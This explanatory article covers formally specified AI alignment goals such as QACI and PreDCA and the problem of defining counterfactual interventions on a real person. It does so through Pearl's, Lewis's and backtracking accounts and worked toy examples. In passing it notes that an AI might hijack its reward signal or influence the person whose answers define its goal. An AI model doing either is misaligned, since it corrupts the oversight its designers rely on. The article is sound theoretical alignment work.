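# Counterfactual interventions on physical humans in formally specified goals

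## Goals that depend on what a person would have answered

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some proposals in the field give a powerful AI a goal written in mathematics that depends on what a particular person would have answered to a different question from the one she received, or what she would have concluded with far more time to think. She is a physical human in the same world that the AI models and acts on, so the designers must define exactly what it means to suppose, contrary to fact, that she received another message, and how to work out what she would then have done. Researchers have proposed several definitions, but these do not all pick out the same hypothetical person, and it is not obvious that any of them picks out the person the designers had in mind.

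### Formal goals and indirect normativity

A formal goal is a goal written as mathematics, so that its content is exact even if nobody can compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay largely sceptical of the approach, compares such a goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number can be defined in one line and has a single correct value, though no computer will ever count it. Mathematicians can still estimate it roughly using the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every 10^30 numbers of that size is prime. Similarly, an AI with a formal goal would have a fixed target that it could only estimate.

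The goal is usually a utility function, which gives each possible state of affairs a number for how good it is. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts an AI built around such a function with a reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward signal and may hijack it. Human values are complex and hard to specify, so a utility function written by listing them would have gaps. For example, a rule that scores outcomes by the welfare of everyone now alive gives no weight to people born next century, and a powerful AI following it would have no reason to leave them anything.

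The alternative is indirect normativity, which Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a short piece by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the utility of a world is how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a related but stronger view in moral philosophy, that the question "what is right?" is itself about where our decision-making would lead if we knew more, or had time to consider more arguments. A designer can use indirect normativity without accepting that theory of moral language, as long as they trust the person's considered answer more than any list of values.

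Asking the real person has two problems. She cannot reflect for a thousand years or answer a million questions, and an AI whose goal depended on her future answers would have a motive to influence them. The AI cannot, however, use ordinary causes to change what she would have said yesterday if yesterday's message had been different, because that is already in the past.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this approach only moves the difficulty. Philosophers disagree about the method of ethics as much as about its conclusions, and every decision about how to model the person is implicitly a moral one. Hunger, for example, makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to suffer seems to underlie empathy, which is a reason to include it. Such choices could lead to very different conclusions after centuries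 of simulated reflection. The objection is strong against anyone who thinks the mathematics makes the goal morally neutral, but weaker against designers who openly choose one person to trust. They need the mathematics only to pick out that person and not a distorted version of her, though even that is hard.

Christiano published the first detailed construction, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, on 21 April 2012. It relies on a mathematical model of a human who reflects in a specified environment. Christiano (2012) takes the term "indirect normativity" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says the construction is not an adequate solution to controlling AI, but that to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly if pursued without restrictions. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), under which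 the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing and serves the human ones. Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) later that year, partly inspired by PreDCA. QACI's goal depends on how a person would have replied to a different computer file. In 2023 Leake and Persson, at the research organisation Orthogonal, stated the proposal mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Kosoy (2023) renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she lists it as a candidate protocol for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. She also hopes to build on a protocol called computational superimitation, once its theory is much further developed.

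### Ana and the file

Suppose that Ana opens a file of random digits on her laptop at 09:00 and sends a reply at 17:00. A backup of the file sits on a server, and her colleague Ben can see her screen. A company runs an accurate model that predicts what Ana is likely to write from what she reads. The designers' formal goal depends on what she would have replied if the file had instead contained the question of how to divide a fund between people alive today and people who will live later.

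The file of random digits that Ana really received is called the factual question, even though it doesn't ask her anything, and the question about the fund is the counterfactual question. The digits work as a marker because two independently drawn files of 100 random digits match with a probability of one in 10^100, so anything else in the world that carries Ana's digits almost certainly got them from the same source. Her real reply at 17:00 contains no information about her view of the fund, so the goal has to use a hypothetical Ana, called the consulted person. Who she is depends on the definition.

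### Estimating the answer

The AI does not need to know what Ana would have replied. Suppose it manages the fund, and she would have chosen either equal shares for present and future people or everything for people alive today. The goal turns each reply into scores for the AI's possible actions, shown here with invented numbers.

| Action | Score if she would have said "equal shares" | Score if she would have said "everything to the present" |
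|---|---|---|
| Spend the whole fund now | 0 | 1 |
| Reserve half for future people | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait a month and study Ana's views | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the AI gives "equal shares" a probability of 60%, the expected score is 0.4 for spending everything, 0.8 for reserving half and 0.9 for waiting, so the AI waits. Reserving half is best only if the probability is above 80%, and spending everything is best only if it is below 10%. This is what Christiano means when he says that an AI uncertain about the outcome of our reflection will still behave sensibly in the meantime.

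He also suggests applying the reflection to actions rather than whole worlds. Possible worlds are vast, and a person might have to become someone very different before she could judge them, while actions are closer to her own experience. She must still understand what the actions would lead to, but Christiano thinks she needs to be only as wise as the AI. If she would approve of an action because of a remote consequence that the AI can't foresee, her approval can't guide the AI. Leake and Persson make the same choice. Their goal assigns scores to actions, and the AI is a separate program that guesses at an action with a high score.

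Better evidence about Ana might raise the estimate from 60% to 95%, but no amount of evidence can settle what "had the file contained a question" means. It could mean that somebody typed the question the day before, or that the digits turned into letters at 09:00. The designers have to specify which in the definition before the AI has anything to estimate.

### World-states, laws and the simplicity prior

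To fill it, they need a mathematical description of Ana's world. A world-state is a complete description of the physical world at one time, under some hypothesis about its laws. In a toy world of three lamps, the state 100 means that only the left lamp is lit. The laws determine which state comes next or, where chance plays a part, how likely each next state is. If the light moves one lamp to the right every second and then returns to the start, the lamps run through 100, 010, 001 and 100 again. A state of Ana's world would include every particle in her laptop and her brain. The file would be an unlabeled pattern somewhere in that description.

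A hypothesis about the world combines laws with a starting state. Several hypotheses can fit the same observations. Someone who has seen the lamps go 100, 010, 001 might suppose that the light circles back to 100, or that it bounces off the end and returns to 010. Leake and Persson include the laws in the description of the initial state. They run their candidate universes on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can carry out any quantum algorithm. If a quantum algorithm can reproduce our physics, then at least one starting tape for this machine produces it.

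The AI cannot treat all hypotheses as equally likely, since there are infinitely many. A simplicity prior is a starting weighting that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. In one version that Leake and Persson suggest, a program of L bits that produces a description after n steps adds 1/(2^L × (n+1))² to that description's weight, and a final rescaling makes the weights sum to one. Each extra bit in the program divides its contribution by four, and each extra step also reduces it.

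Ana's case shows why such a weighting matters. Under one hypothesis, ordinary physics governs her all day. Another matches it on everything that ever happens, but adds a clause that if the file ever contains a question about a fund, Ana replies "spend it all". The file never contained that question, so observations can't distinguish the two hypotheses and only the prior can. If the clause takes just 20 extra bits to state, the formula cuts the second hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion.

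That protection depends on the language used to measure length. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for the functions that machine-learning models learn. Choosing a different universal Turing machine can make the probability of any given function under a simplicity prior as large or as small as one likes. The same holds for hypotheses about Ana. In a language with a one-symbol command for the strange clause, the clause adds almost no length. When the task is to predict what will really happen, evidence gradually outweighs a poor choice of language. There may never be such evidence about a reply to a question that nobody asked, in which case the choice of language permanently affects the answer.

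### Four things a definition must settle

Even when the designers have one hypothesis, including its states and laws, they still have to specify which reply they mean. To do this, they must decide how to locate Ana or the file, what to change, what to hold fixed, and where to read the answer.

The first problem is locating the digits, because they occur in more than one place. They are in the laptop's memory and on the server, and the light from the screen carries them to Ben. If the company's model receives whatever Ana reads, they are there too. Suppose a search for the digits finds the server's copy, and the definition replaces that copy with the fund question. Nothing changes on the laptop, so Ana opens her random digits at 09:00 and sends the reply she really sent, which the goal then treats as her view of the fund. The designers could try to locate Ana herself, as a body, a program,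 or an agent who could have stopped the AI from being built. They would then have to define what counts as Ana, and a sufficiently accurate model of her might count too.

Even if the location is right, the change could apply to the laptop's memory at 09:00, to the light leaving the screen, or to the actions of whoever created the file the day before. If only the light changes, Ana reads the question on the screen, but when she prints the file to think it over on paper, she finds a page of digits. Instead of changing her surroundings, some definitions put a model of her in a new setting or suppose that a program representing her gives a different output.

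Ana's reply depends just as much on what the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Suppose the laptop's memory changes at 09:00 and everything else in the world at that moment stays the same. Ana still remembers that a colleague told her to expect random digits, and the backup still contains them. By noon she may have compared the two copies and decided that someone has tampered with her machine, and her reply at 17:00 could be a complaint to the IT department. If the past also changes, so that a colleague wrote the question and warned her it was coming, she can spend the day on the fund. But the colleague may only have written about funds if the week before had been quite different, and Ana would have lived through that week too, which could change her reply.

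The last decision is what counts as Ana's answer. The natural place to look is her outbox at 17:00. A looser rule, such as "the first later message that answers the question", might pick up a note Ben sent by 11:00 after reading the question over her shoulder. It might also pick up a predicted reply from the company's model, which could produce one within seconds. The time also matters, since Ana may favour present people at noon and change her mind by 17:00.

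In each of these cases, changing one decision can change the reply even if the other three stay the same. None of the four decisions follows from the others, and physics does not settle them either. Physical laws determine what follows from an altered state, but not which altered state counts as the one in which Ana received the question. If the designers leave any of the four decisions open, the goal has no definite value, and an AI given that goal would have to settle the matter in a way they did not choose.

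## Causal counterfactuals: changing one event and keeping the laws

The most familiar way to define what Ana would have replied is causal. The designers suppose that she had received a different file and work out the effects using the laws that govern everything else. The philosopher David Lewis described this idea in terms of possible worlds, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave it its standard mathematical form. Both accounts work well for everyday questions. In a deterministic world, however, a different file requires either a break in the laws or a different past, and Ana's reply can depend on which the designers choose.

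### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Background variables, whose values come from outside the model, stand for everything else that matters, and a probability distribution over them represents uncertainty about the case at hand. The intervention do(Q = q′) replaces the equation for Q with the constant q′ and leaves every other equation alone. Q's usual causes no longer affect it, so the change spreads only to Q's effects.

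Working out what would have happened in one particular case takes three steps, which Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction: use what really happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: apply do(Q = q′) to the model.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated background.

Suppose a question Q can be 0 or 1, and a person's answer follows the rule A = Q xor U, so A is 1 if Q and U differ and 0 if they match. U is a background condition, such as her mood that day, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She receives Q = 0 and answers A = 1. The abduction step gives U = 1, the only value that fits. The action step sets Q to 1, and the prediction step gives A = 1 xor 1 = 0 with certainty. Conditioning on Q = 1 without using the observation would leave U equally likely to be 0 or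 1, and so give each answer a probability of 50%. Pearl's own example is a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Both guesses have the same chance of winning, but a player who has just won can be sure that the other guess would have lost.

The certainty comes from the equation, which question-and-answer data can't establish. Suppose the person instead ignores the question, so that A = U. She still gives each answer to each question half the time, even if an experimenter picks the questions, so no experiment that asks her one question per mood could distinguish the two rules. But under the second rule, her answer to Q = 1 would have been 1 rather than 0. Pearl says that counterfactuals require the functional relationships between the variables and the distribution of the unobserved factors, which is more than experiments alone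 provide. An AI might learn more about how Ana would have answered by studying how her brain processes text than by collecting thousands of her replies.

Abduction also ties the consulted person to Ana as she was that day. It can draw on her old emails and her conversations with Ben. Without this step, the goal would use an average over all the people Ana could be under the model.

Christiano's Arbital piece on indirect decision theory writes "do(a)" for an action of the AI and gives it no interpretation, on the grounds that idealised reflection can supply one later. The designers can't leave the meaning of do(Q = q′) to Ana in the same way, because they need that meaning to pick out the Ana whose reflection would supply it.

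### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis published his account in 1973 and refined it in 1979. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the world most similar to ours among the possible worlds where A happens. A lot then depends on what counts as similar. A world in which Ana reads the fund question, shrugs and sends the reply she really sent looks more like ours than one in which she spends the day on it, but that doesn't make it what would have happened. The philosopher Kit Fine made this objection with a more dramatic case. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, a world where the launch system happened to fail would resemble ours more than one with a nuclear war. Lewis answered with a ranking of what matters, which Dunn, in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*, lays out. In order of importance, the most similar world should:

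1. avoid large and widespread violations of our laws;
2. match ours exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid small, local violations;
4. resemble ours approximately elsewhere, though this counts for little or nothing.

On this ranking, the most similar world where Ana receives the question matches ours exactly until just before 09:00. Then a "small miracle", a tiny local violation of our laws, puts the question in her file, and the laws hold again afterwards. It would probably take a second miracle, in her brain, to make her send the same reply as in our world. Even then, the later world would match ours only approximately, because light from the screen has already carried the question to Ben.

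The miracle is needed because, if the laws are deterministic in both directions, the complete state at one moment fixes the states at all others. Suppose the light in the three-lamp example is circling to the right and the state now is 100. For it to have been 010 instead, the state a second ago would have had to be 100 rather than 001, the state before that 001 rather than 010, and so on back to the beginning. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe this as a dilemma. For an event to have been different, either the laws were broken or the background conditions were different. If Ana's file had contained the question at 09:00 with no law broken, the world would have differed at every earlier moment. Surgery keeps the real past and breaks the laws once, at the point where the digits become a question.

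Pearl's interventions take the same side of the dilemma. He objected to Lewis's reliance on similarity, and in a passage quoted in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), he says that his own counterfactuals rest directly on the mechanisms that produce the worlds. The two accounts are formally close. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) examines an earlier claim that, for models without causal loops, Pearl's framework puts no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's, and finds it correct in a sense. The main difference is that the modeller uses judgment to rank worlds by similarity in Lewis's account and to choose the variables and equations in Pearl's.

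The dilemma would be less severe if the laws involved chance. If a quantum device generated Ana's 100 digits, it could have produced digits that encode the fund question without breaking any law or changing the past before the draw. The chance of drawing those digits is one in 10^100.

### Elga's egg

Lewis hoped that his ranking would explain why later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse, even though it doesn't refer to the direction of time. A small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but he thought making a different past converge on our present would take a huge one, because it would have to produce every trace that the real past left. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* (2001), Elga showed that a small miracle can be enough for convergence too.

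In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If the laws are run backwards from 8:05, air waves and vibrations in the pan converge on the egg, gather it into a ball and throw it up into its shell. This requires perfect coordination among an enormous number of particles. If a few molecules in the pan start out of place, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the egg stays in the pan. Further back in time, it cools and rots. In the ordinary direction of time, a rotten slime turns into a warm fried egg that nobody cracked, and light leaves Gretta's kitchen carrying images of something that never happened. This world matches ours exactly after 8:05 and contains only one tiny violation of law, so on Lewis's ranking it is as close to ours as the world where a few neurons fire differently and Gretta puts the egg back in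 the fridge.

A similar construction creates a problem in Ana's case. Suppose the digits in her laptop's memory at 09:00 are replaced with the question. Surgery attaches this altered world-state to the real past and runs the laws forwards, so Ana reads the question. But one could instead attach it to the real future and run the laws backwards. The question is then in the file at 09:00, an equally small miracle turns it back into digits an instant later, and Ana spends the day as she really did. The goal would take her real reply as her view of the fund. If more of history lies after 09:00 than before it, this world even does better on the second item in Lewis's ranking. Dunn discusses the same problem for an egg cracked early in the history of the universe.

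Lewis replied that worlds like Elga's contain "counter-entropic funny-business", which makes them dissimilar to ours in the same way that miracles do. Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, tries to make this precise by adding two laws to the usual ones. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a particular large-scale state with very low entropy, meaning that relatively few microscopic arrangements could make it up. The second is a uniform probability distribution over those arrangements. Elga's world starts with high entropy, so it violates the first of these laws. But Loewer suspects that there are still a few worlds in which a small miracle makes Nixon press the button, no records form, and a second small miracle brings everything back to our history. Even one such world would make Lewis's account give the wrong answer about Nixon. Loewer therefore bases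 counterfactuals directly on the probabilities, which give such worlds almost no weight.

Dunn keeps Lewis's single most similar world and adds a rule against violating the laws of the special sciences, which he takes to include the second law of thermodynamics. He also stops comparing the length of a matching past with the length of a matching future, which deals with the problem of the early egg. He has reservations about Loewer's approach, partly because counterfactuals would no longer be simply true or false. That matters less for a formal goal, since the AI already averages scores over Ana's possible replies.

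An easier solution than any of these is to write the direction of time into the definition. The designers can require the past to match the real one up to 09:00 and run the laws only forwards from the altered state. Lewis avoided this because he wanted to explain the asymmetry between past and future, but the designers only need a definite reply. Elga's objection is serious for them only if they define the goal by "the most similar world" and leave an AI to find that world.

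### Keeping the laws and changing the past

The other option is backtracking, which keeps the laws throughout and changes the past. Von Kügelgen and colleagues wrote what they believe is the first general formal account of it. In their main example, X equals a background term U_X, Y = X + U_Y, and Z = X + Y + U_Z. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the three background terms must be 1, 1 and −1.

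An intervention that set Y to 3 would leave X at 1, so Z would be 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Under backtracking, Y = 3 requires X + U_Y = 3, which can happen in infinitely many ways. If only U_Y changes, Z is again 3. If only X changes, X rises to 2 and Z is 4. If X and U_Y each rise by 0.5, Z is 3.5.

To weigh these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "backtracking conditional", P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each alternative background u* if the real background is u. They keep only the pairs of worlds in which the real world fits the observations and the alternative fits the supposition, then calculate Z in the remaining alternatives. Suppose each alternative background term follows a normal distribution centred on its real value, and let r be the variance for U_X divided by the variance for U_Y. The expected value of Z is then 3 + r/(1 + r). This is close to 3 if U_X varies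 much less than U_Y, 3.5 if the variances are equal, and close to 4 if U_X varies much more.

Observations generally can't determine r, because all observations are of the real world. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make this point about backtracking conditionals in general, and recommend testing how much the answer changes under different choices. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, instead select the alternatives by distance. When the evidence leaves the real background uncertain, their main method moves each candidate background to the nearest one that makes the supposition true, which minimises the average squared distance. They acknowledge that this is a choice about which histories to prefer, and that keeping the laws doesn't require it.

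Backtracking can also fail to give any answer. If Y always equals X under the laws, no change to the background can make them differ. An intervention can always set Y to any value the modeller likes.

### Two ways to give Ana the question

Liu and colleagues describe a factory in which one stop signal controls the indicators on two production lines. Both indicators show "stop". If an intervention switches the first indicator to "go", the second still shows "stop", because the signal has not changed. Under backtracking, the first indicator can show "go" only if the signal was different, so the second shows "go" as well.

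Ana's laptop and the server are in the same position, since both copies came from a file that a colleague created the day before. Surgery on the laptop's memory at 09:00 leaves the original digits on the server, so Ana could end up writing to the IT department. But the surgery doesn't affect Ana until she opens the file. Her memories and opinions at 09:00 are all real, so the person consulted is the real Ana in a slightly impossible situation.

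The designers could remove contradictions by moving the surgery earlier, but each step back makes more of Ana's life differ from the real one. If they alter the original file before the computer copies it, the laptop and the server agree, but the colleague still remembers creating random digits. If they instead alter a few neurons in the colleague's brain so that he decides to write the question, he remembers writing it, but he can warn Ana that it is coming. If he does, she spends an evening knowing about the fund, which the real Ana never did.

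Backtracking removes all the contradictions, but the designers lose control of how much of her life changes. Suppose the question reaches her laptop in three lawful histories, and the backtracking conditional gives them the invented weights below. The last column shows each history's probability when we suppose that the question arrived.

| History | Server backup | Ana before 09:00 | Weight | Probability |
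|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana spent the spring worrying about pensions and asked for the question | Question | Different opinions | 1 in 200 | 83% |
| The colleague thought of the question himself | Question | Much the same | 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| An intruder planted it on the laptop | Digits | Much the same | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

Here the goal would mostly depend on an Ana with different opinions, because people tend to receive questions about things they already care about. The third history also shows that backtracking doesn't guarantee matching copies. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves a general version of this. For any intervention in a model where each complete set of values comes from exactly one background, some change to the background produces the same result.

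Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that backtracking can't distinguish between models where X causes Y, Y causes X, or both have a common cause, as long as each background produces the same values in all three. In the first history, Ana's worry about pensions causes the question and, quite possibly, the reply. A goal based on backtracking would treat that reply as her answer even if reading the question had no effect on it.

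De Aguas and Jullum offer a partial remedy, in which the modeller lists the background conditions that may change and holds the rest at their real values. If the designers hold everything about Ana's opinions fixed, the first history is ruled out and the second has a probability of about 99%. But if the colleague would have written such a question only if Ana had asked for it, and nobody could have broken into the laptop, then no lawful history is left and the goal has no defined value.

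Surgery seems closer than backtracking to what the designers mean by "what Ana would have replied", provided the question is short enough or ordinary enough that she has no reason to look for the backup. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and others, which found that people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a hypothetical event, and that most don't when asked directly about its effects. The designers are asking about an effect, which favours surgery. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) argues that backtracking is better suited to questions about how individuals respond to changed circumstances. That may be true when the change leaves the individual the same, but in Ana's case it can change her too.

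### Physics does not come with variables

Both methods have so far relied on variables such as "the question", "the backup" and "Ana's opinions", but a world-state has no such labels. Loewer recalls Bertrand Russell's 1913 observation that the fundamental laws describe how the whole state of an isolated system evolves, but don't specify which parts of it cause which parts of a later state. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* makes the related complaint that Pearl's notation can obscure what an intervention is, because it uses do() both for an operation on a model and for an action in the world.

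In the lamp world, the result of a counterfactual change depends on how the state is labelled. Suppose the state is 100, so the number of lit lamps is odd, and we ask what the state would be if that number were even and everything else stayed the same. If "everything else" means the left and middle lamps, the right lamp has to come on, which gives 101. If it means the middle and right lamps, the left one has to go off, which gives 000. Either pair of lamps, together with odd or even, describes the state completely, and the laws of the lamp world give no reason to prefer either description.

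Replacing Ana's question has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A variable for the question would assign a text to each world-state, but a vast number of states share the same text, including states where Ana is asleep or was never born. The designers need a rule that takes the real state and a new text and gives one altered state, or at least a weighted set of them. "Change the file and keep the rest" is such a rule only once they have defined which physical facts make up the file.

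Backtracking also needs labels, because in deterministic physics the only background condition is the complete initial state of the universe, and no part of that state is marked as Ana's opinions. Loewer's point that a single large-scale state is compatible with microscopic states that lead to very different large-scale futures offers some hope. Perhaps some lawful history looks exactly like ours to everyone in it until the evening before, when tiny differences lead the colleague to write the question. Ana would then be the same in every way that matters. But to select that history over one where she spent the spring worrying about pensions, the designers would have to define mathematically when two histories look the same and which features of Ana matter. Coding maps are QACI's attempt to supply the missing variable for the file. They are mathematical functions that read a text from a physical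 state and write another in its place.

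## Replacing the question inside a physical state

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) defines Ana's file without specifying its location. The formula pairs every program that can read the file out of a complete world-state with every program that can write another file in its place, and gives each pair a weight. The consulted person is whoever lives in the rewritten states, so the weights determine which Ana the goal depends on.

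### A random file and a day to reply

A computer generates a large random file and the user opens it. After a fixed period, such as a day, she sends a file back. Leake suggests a random file of several gigabytes and a period of about a week in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. The user knows the plan in advance. The file will almost certainly look random, which leaves her no question to answer, but if it contains readable text, she spends the period answering it. The designers then launch the AI, whose goal depends on what she would have sent back if she had received a different file.

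Leake wanted to search for something less abstract than PreDCA's agents, and chose strings of bits because long random ones make reliable markers.

Because the user has been prepared, she is also less likely than she would be after surgery to suspect tampering and write to the IT department. The designers have told her what a readable file means. Random digits would almost never spell out a question, so if she finds one, she can conclude that she is probably the hypothetical Ana in a formula. Leake considers whether a user might go mad on realising this, and replies that some people understand the idea well enough to carry on as planned. That may be true, but it limits the choice of user to those people.

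The designers also create two large pieces of data called observations, one before the random file and one after it but before the launch. Leake and Persson suggest including a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and an explanation of the whole plan. The formula locates the first observation somewhere in the history of a candidate universe, locates the file in the future of that state, and requires the second observation to come after the file. A universe that happens to contain Ana's digits but not Wikipedia gets very little weight.

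### Splitting a world-state and rebuilding it

Two programs, f and g, make the replacement. The program f takes a complete world-state and returns a pair (b, τ), where b is the string in the file and τ describes everything else, including Ana. The program g takes a string b′ and τ, and returns a complete world-state. If f reads Ana's digits from the laptop's memory, then g can write the fund question into the same memory and reconstruct the rest of the world from τ.

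Leake and Persson require every pair to pass a round-trip test. For every string b″ of the same length as the original, f(g(b″, τ)) must equal (b″, τ), meaning that f must recover both the string g wrote and the same remainder.

The replacement must have exactly as many bits as the original, because otherwise, as Leake and Persson put it, "replacing bits" would make little sense. The designers pad a shorter question with zeros and can't ask one longer than the file. If Ana's 100 digits use two digits for each character, they have room for 50 characters, enough for the 48 in "How should we split the fund across generations?" The rule also affected an earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. In that version, the question shown to the user leaves out the original random file, because including it would make the new question longer than the old one. The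 limit matters less when gigabytes are available.

The round-trip test doesn't constrain the rest of the rebuilt world. Suppose a world-state has four bits, where the first two are the message and the last two are the person, and the real state is 10|11. In the obvious pair of programs, called the plain pair here, f returns the message and the person separately, and g writes a new message in front of the same person. Given the message 01, g produces 01|11.

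A rival pair stores τ as the person xor the message, where xor gives 1 wherever two bits differ. In the real state, τ is 11 xor 10, which is 01. To rebuild a state, the rival's g writes the new message and computes the person as τ xor that message. The original message correctly gives 10|11. But with message 01, the person becomes 01 xor 01, which is 00, so the state is 01|00. The rival therefore replaces the person along with the question, even though it passes the round-trip test for all four messages.

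| New message | Person under the plain pair | Person under the rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 (the real one) | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |

Many more rivals pass the test, which allows any assignment of four different states to the four messages, and 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 of these assignments keep 10|11 for the real message. Some pairs pass without keeping 10|11. For example, f could return the message with an empty τ, and g could write 00 for the person every time, which would discard the real person and turn the real message into 10|00. In the dialogue, Leake admits that the condition leaves f and g "a lot of degrees of freedom", perhaps too many, and adds further factors to narrow them down.

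### What the location function weighs

The location function, Loc, combines these factors. For a pair (f, g) and a world-state ω in which f finds the file, the weight is:

K(f, g) × δ(ω) × the average over all b′ of [SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) ÷ (running time of g + running time of f)]

K is the simplicity of the two programs, and δ(ω) is the weight of ω in the period the formula searches. Loc outputs a weighted set of insertion functions, each of which takes a new string and returns a world-state. If several pairs give the same insertion function, Loc adds their weights.

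The simplicity factor is the same kind of weighting as the simplicity prior over hypotheses. It mainly prevents f from containing the file. A program could find Ana's digits in any world if its code listed them, but 100 random digits take about 332 bits to write down. Under the formula that divides a program's weight by four for each extra bit, those bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 10^200. A program that reads the digits from the laptop needs only a description of how the laptop stores them. Leake and Persson measure the simplicity of f and g together, so anything the two programs share counts once.

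Different searches can share information too. One description might explain how to extract the contents of a particular laptop's memory from physics, and each search then needs to add only a time and a memory range. Finding Ana's reply therefore takes a shorter additional description if it is on the same laptop as her question than if it is on Ben's phone. Leake rejects letting the searches share the observations in the same way, because f could then return an observation as a constant without finding it in the world.

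Dividing by running time penalises slow programs, but it probably does little against a rival like the one above. The program g already has to write out a complete world-state, including every particle in the laptop and in Ana, so a few billion extra operations on the file would hardly change its running time. The penalty mainly affects programs that do long calculations, such as simulating the physics of a whole day.

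The digits stay in Ana's laptop for hours, so a program that reads the laptop's memory would find them at 09:00, at noon and at 17:00. The closest-in-time rule chooses among these matches. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the states with the greatest weight under δ. This weight falls with roughly the square of the number of steps from the search's starting point, so a state ten times as far in the future has about a hundredth of the weight. Leake and Persson intend the rule to select the earliest match, before anyone hostile has had time to plant copies. But δ also includes the probability of each state, so a later state can be selected if it is much more probable than an earlier one.

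SimilarPasts measures how much history the rebuilt state shares with the real one. It goes through every state p that could have come earlier and adds up

P(p) × P(ω from p) × P(ω′ from p),

where ω is the real state, ω′ is the rebuilt one, and each P is a weight based on the laws of the candidate universe. The sum is large if some probable earlier state could easily have led to either of them. A reply to a reader under Leake and Persson's post describes the calculation as something like a dot product of distributions over world-states.

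### Which pair wins in the four-bit world

To use SimilarPasts on 10|11, we need to know how the state came about. Suppose the person was already 11 and a random message arrived that she has not read, so each of the states 00|11, 01|11, 10|11 and 11|11 had a probability of 1/4. For every message, the plain pair gives a state that could have followed from the same past, so its score is always 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and its average is also 1/16. The rival gives a possible state only for the real message, so its average is a quarter of that, or 1/64.

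Now suppose that xor adds five bits to the rival's description and that the rival takes six steps where the plain pair takes four. With these invented figures, the rival's weight falls by a factor of 1,024 for complexity and by a third for running time. SimilarPasts reduces it by another factor of four, so in this history the rival's total weight is about 1/6,000 of the plain pair's.

Other histories lead to the same four bits. The first three histories in the table below take one step, and the last takes two. The scores do not include the weights for closeness in time.

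| How the state came about | Plain pair's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|
| The person was 11, and a random message arrived that she has not read | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| The person was 01, a random message arrived, and reading it changed her to 01 xor the message | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| The person's state was random, and she chose the message that matched it | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| The person's state was random, and an unrelated random message arrived later | 5/256 | 2/256 |

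In the second history, the rival is arguably right. Reading 10 changed the person from 01 to 11, so if she had read 01, she would now be 00. The plain pair would combine the message 01 with a mind that had already reacted to 10, as if Ana had spent the morning looking at random digits and then found a question in their place.

The third history has the same scores, but the rival is wrong. The person who would have chosen 01 was a different person from the start. SimilarPasts can't distinguish cases where the message changed the person from cases where a different person chose the message, because both have the same possible final states. Backtracking had this problem too when Ana's worry about pensions led her to ask for a question about the fund.

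The closest-in-time rule helps in the second history because it makes f look for the message at the earliest possible moment, before the person has read it. The state is then 10|01, and the plain pair gives the right person for every message. The rule doesn't help in the third history, because the person's state differs before any message exists. A random file does help there, since nothing about Ana influences its contents.

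SimilarPasts has a much stronger effect for longer messages. If a rival gives impossible states for every n-bit string except the real one, its average is 1/2^n of the plain pair's. For Ana's file, the plain pair's average is about 10^100 times larger, which far outweighs any likely difference in complexity or running time. The same effect can also work against the plain pair. In the second history, with a two-bit message and no closest-in-time rule, the plain pair still wins because it is simpler. If the other factors stayed the same, the rival would overtake it at 11 bits.

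However, SimilarPasts gives almost no protection to any particular question, because it is an average over all possible strings. A pair could work like the plain pair for every file except the fund question, where it also changes Ana's opinion of future people, and it would lose only one of about 10^100 terms. Even if the pair changed her for every readable question, which are the only questions the designers want to ask, it would lose very little, because almost all strings of that length are gibberish.

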